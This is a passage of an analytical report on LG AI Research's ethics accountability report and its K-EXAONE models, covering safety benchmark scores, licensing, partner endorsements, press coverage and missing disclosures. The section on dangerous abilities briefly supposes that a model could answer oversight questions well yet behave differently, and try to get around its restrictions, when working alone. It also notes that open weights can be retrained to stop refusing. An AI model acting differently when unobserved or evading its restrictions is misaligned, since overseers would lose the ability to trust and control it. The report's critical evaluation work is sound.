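LG published more about K-EXAONE 2.0, a 750-billion-parameter model that it released on 31 July. The model card, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, has results from both KGC-SAFETY and ROK-FORTRESS. Higher is safer on both:

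| Model | KGC-SAFETY | ROK-FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

These figures are the best evidence so far of how meaningful the 96.1% score is. K-EXAONE scored four points higher than Qwen3.5 on LG's test but 25 points lower on ROK-FORTRESS. ROK-FORTRESS covers only weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive military information, and its prompts use elaborate tricks, so a lower score is unsurprising. But the tests also rank the models differently. Lee and colleagues scored K-EXAONE themselves and also placed it among the riskier models. They cautioned that they had refined their attacks using American models, which makes the ranking of Korean models harder to interpret.

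K-EXAONE 2.0 did much better and had the highest score of the five on both tests. *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as one of the model's clearest strengths. The gain of nearly 29 points on ROK-FORTRESS is more informative than the gain on KGC-SAFETY, because people outside LG wrote the ROK-FORTRESS questions. Lee and colleagues have made 791 of the 1,235 tasks public, with the grading rules. This lets others check LG's figure. It also lets any developer train on the tasks, even by accident, though there is no sign that LG did so.

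In its announcement, LG averaged the two results into a single safety score of 94.6. Reporting them separately would be better. If KGC-SAFETY still has 2,260 items, K-EXAONE 2.0 failed only four or five of them, so the test can measure almost no further improvement in safety.

### Safe answers and dangerous abilities

Both benchmarks score what a model writes in reply to a prompt. They don't measure whether it could carry out a dangerous task. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to. This matters more for EXAONE than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model like EXAONE can retrain it to stop refusing.

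LG has also dropped a legal safeguard. K-EXAONE's licence barred people from using the model to spread misinformation, promote discrimination or cause harm. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such conditions, although LG still tells users in the model card not to use the model maliciously.

The future-risk domain has a similar limit. It includes loss of control over AI and collusion between AI agents, but KGC-SAFETY can test for these only with prompts, either questions about them or invitations to take part. A model could answer questions about human oversight faultlessly and then behave differently while working alone on a long task. To check for this, testers would have to give the model tools and a goal, and watch whether it tried to get around its restrictions.

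Such tests are becoming more relevant as EXAONE improves at this kind of work. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real software bugs, LG's score rose from 49.4% with K-EXAONE to 68.2% with K-EXAONE 2.0. The safety results on the K-EXAONE 2.0 model card cover only the two prompt-based benchmarks.

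## How have outsiders received the report, and what can they check?

Most of the praise for LG's ethics work comes from organisations that work with LG, and news coverage of the 2025 report mostly follows LG's announcements. There seems to be little independent criticism of the report. Outsiders have paid more attention to the EXAONE models, but have mainly tested their capabilities rather than their safety.

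### UNESCO and the UN human rights office

UNESCO is LG's closest partner in this work. LG AI Research dates the partnership to 2023. In May 2024 the two agreed to make a free online course on AI ethics, due by the end of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Partners with UNESCO to Create 'AI Ethics Platform'*. LG later moved the date to the first half of 2026 and then to May. The course opened on 20 July 2026.

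Coursera, the education company that hosts the course, says it takes nine hours, is available in 11 languages and requires no advanced technical knowledge. By late August, Coursera's UNESCO page showed 13,516 learners and an average rating of 4.6. The learner count probably includes people who enrolled but didn't finish.

LG supplied some of the teaching material from its own experience, including its project reviews and EXAONE Nexus. LG mentions in its description of this material, but not in its main account of the reviews, that a project can't move to the next stage in its project-management system until the team has completed the assessment. This makes the assessment hard to skip, but completing it doesn't mean the team has fixed the problems it identifies.

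UNESCO is not a neutral judge of LG's practices, because its own course presents some of them as examples. Its officials have mostly praised the course, not the report. In LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO Globally Launch the Global MOOC on Ethics of AI*, UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, welcomed the course as a way to turn principles into practice. Neither that announcement nor the 2025 report mentions any UNESCO check on how well LG follows the Recommendation.

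Peggy Hicks, a director at the UN human rights office, praised K-AUT at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. She said LG's approach was grounded in universal human rights but could also reflect a particular society, which was "exactly the direction we are aiming for". The quote comes from an AI-translated article in the Asia Business Daily, so her exact words may have been different.

Hicks's office had organised the session with UNESCO, and LG's head of strategy was one of the speakers. LG had also presented its practices at a 2025 Seoul roundtable involving the office. The office's ties to LG are looser than UNESCO's, so her praise deserves some weight. But she was endorsing a general design and did not comment on the more disputed Korean risks, such as those that draw on the National Security Act.

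### The IEEE certificate

The IEEE Standards Association, part of an international engineering organisation, is another partner. Its *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* repeats the main figures from the 2025 report without testing them. It also overstates one by describing LG as "closing" about 82% of the risks it found, when LG's figure counts only remedies carried out.

The article ends by recommending the association's certification programme, CertifAIEd, to other companies. LG's example helps promote that programme. In September 2024, LG AI Research became the first organisation in South Korea authorised to carry out CertifAIEd assessments. A year later, LG Electronics' ThinQ ON, a voice-controlled hub for home appliances, became the first AI product to receive the certificate.

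The process began with an application and an agreement on the assessment's scope. LG AI Research then assessed its sister company's product on accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. Finally, the IEEE Standards Association carried out its own three-stage verification before awarding the certificate.

Without the last step, LG would have been certifying itself. But neither organisation explains in its account whether IEEE's reviewers tested the device or only checked LG's documents. LG's summary of the results contains no scores. Under algorithmic bias, LG lists optimisation for Korean, "bias prevention algorithms" and plans to adapt the product for other regions, but doesn't say how often the hub misunderstands older people or speakers with regional accents.

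The published evidence shows that LG Electronics has procedures for managing risks such as biased results, and that an outside body accepted LG AI Research's assessment of those procedures. It is too thin to support LG's claim that the certificate means such risks "are blocked in advance".

The certificate covers ThinQ ON, not the EXAONE models. LG's other certificates are for management systems. LG Uplus obtained one for managing its AI services (ISO/IEC 42001) in June 2025, and LG AI Research obtained one for information security (ISO 27001) a year later, as ZDNet Korea reported. Neither standard tests whether a language model gives safe answers.

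### The press and the "only company in the world"

On the day LG published the 2025 report, The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Releases Ethics Accountability Report* stated that LG was the only company in the world to have disclosed every year since 2023 how it implements the UNESCO Recommendation. The article presents this as fact without giving evidence, and it quotes only LG's leaders.

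Proving the claim would require a search of company disclosures around the world. LG is not the only company that reports regularly on responsible AI, since Microsoft and Google do too. Their reports don't use the UNESCO Recommendation as their main framework, so LG's narrower claim could be true. That would make LG's choice of framework unusual, but it wouldn't show that LG behaves more ethically than companies that use another one.

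Coverage of LG's other announcements has been similar. ZDNet Korea's article on the UNESCO course closely follows LG's press release, and the regulatory news service MLex labelled its summary, *South Korea's LG AI Research, Unesco launch open global AI-ethics learning project* (2026), "Official Statement". *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026), an article on K-EXAONE 2.0, gave LG's average safety score of 94.6 but not the two very different results it averages.

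This is common in business news, but it means several articles with the same figure may all depend on one LG announcement. None of these articles quotes a civil-society group or an independent academic on the accountability report, though someone may have criticised it elsewhere.

### Outside tests of performance

Outsiders have tested EXAONE's performance several times, and LG includes the favourable results in the 2025 report. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that EXAONE 4.0, which it considered South Korea's best model, was 5.9 months behind the leading American model. In January 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K-EXAONE seventh in the world among open-weight models.

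The South Korean government also compares models in its programme for home-grown AI, which eliminates teams in stages. K-EXAONE came first in all three parts of the first evaluation in January 2026. The second, in August, was closer. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported these results:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Highest score | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
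| Artificial Analysis tests | 25 | 11.9 (Motif Technologies) | 9.48 |
| National Information Society Agency tests | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the next round. *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (이, 2026) points out that Motif was eliminated despite having the highest Artificial Analysis score of any Korean model. According to *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전* (박, 2026), LG's co-head Woohyung Lim acknowledged that its improvement since the first round might look modest. Lim described the larger model as a necessary step towards competing with the world's best.

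Safety was a small part of this evaluation. It was one of seven subjects in the National Information Society Agency's tests, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long documents, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about two of the evaluation's 100 points.

The government published only the highest score and the average for each part, so LG's safety score is unknown. LG's total for the seven subjects must have been between about 12.0 and 13.4 out of 15, because a lower score would have required another team to beat SK Telecom. A total in that range is consistent with either a very good or a very bad safety result.

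LG announced a newer model, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November. The figures in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) are LG's own measurements. They cover office automation, web browsing and software development, but not safety.

### Outside tests of safety

The government has published at least one dedicated safety evaluation of a Korean model, but it was of Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, not EXAONE. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that Kanana scored higher than models from Meta and Mistral on various safety tests.

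The Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body, has tested many more models: 42 by August 2026, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). It is not clear whether EXAONE was among them. The institute kept its results private after opening in November 2024, but ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026 that it would gradually start to publish them. Money Today also found that South Korea had no procedure for testing models before release, so LG could release K-EXAONE 2.0 without an official safety test.

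The best outside evidence on EXAONE's safety is therefore the ROK-FORTRESS study by Scale AI and the institute, which placed K-EXAONE among the riskier models. The institute has ties to LG too. LG AI Research spoke at its 2025 Seoul forum and took part in its safety consortium, and LG Electronics signed a cooperation agreement with it in June 2025. Its researchers nevertheless published an unflattering result, so a partner's findings can be informative when the partner has run its own test.

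### Does releasing the models make AI more inclusive?

LG says its open-weight releases help keep the benefits of AI from going only to a few. How well that claim holds up depends partly on the licence. Under EXAONE 4.0's research and education licence, a small company could study the model but not simply build a product on it.

LG also used its own licence for the first K-EXAONE, while SK Telecom was already using Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a model. 서 (2026) compared the licences of the four teams in the second round in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. By then, LG had switched to Apache 2.0 for K-EXAONE 2.0. Upstage also allowed commercial use but required developers to put "Solar" in the names of models built from Upstage's, and Motif required written permission for commercial use.

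LG AI Research said it had changed the licence to promote openness and adoption. This suggests the earlier terms had been an obstacle, although LG didn't say so directly. The change makes LG's claim about inclusion more convincing, but it also removed the old licence's ban on harmful uses.

Hardware is still a barrier, because K-EXAONE 2.0's 750 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each. A large company or a university computing centre can manage that, but most schools and small firms can't. EXAONE 4.0 is much easier to run but has the stricter licence. An industry source told 서 that high running costs can limit the value of even a very capable model.

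LG is trying another approach with K-EXAONE 2.5, which developers can use free over the internet without expensive hardware of their own. This is probably more useful to a small company than a huge download. It also lets LG cut off people who misuse the model, but users have to rely on LG to keep the service running and free.

### What a reader can check in the report

Readers can use the UNESCO index in the 2025 report to check what LG has disclosed on a subject. For example, the entry on environment and ecosystems lists six pages, none of which gives a figure for energy use or emissions. Two related entries, on environmental values and sustainability, add a few more pages, which also contain no such figures. These pages include an outline of the UNESCO course, which has a module on the environment, and a mention of a speech about EXAONE's environmental benefits.

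This omission is awkward because K-AUT lists concealing or understating AI's environmental impact as a risk. LG may not have calculated a figure, and leaving one out does not necessarily mean hiding it. But readers would learn more about K-EXAONE's environmental impact from the amount of electricity used to train it than from all six pages listed in the index entry.

The entry on gender points to the same six pages. They contain a promise not to discriminate and a reference to gender conflict as a Korean risk, but no test of whether EXAONE treats men and women differently.

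The report also has no assurance statement, in which an outside auditor explains which figures they checked and how. Companies often include one in their sustainability reports. Without one, readers have to trust LG's count of 219 risks and its record of which remedies teams carried out. An auditor could check both without LG publishing confidential project files.

The report also has no incident log. LG describes problems it found in project reviews and red teaming, but not failures or complaints after release. It could report what goes wrong in ChatEXAONE, for example, since it runs that service itself. Even a short list would help readers judge whether LG's reviews are catching the problems that matter to users.

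In the 2025 report, LG doesn't name any dangerous ability that would lead it to withhold a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It may have set such a limit internally or published one elsewhere. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. LG was not one of the original signatories.
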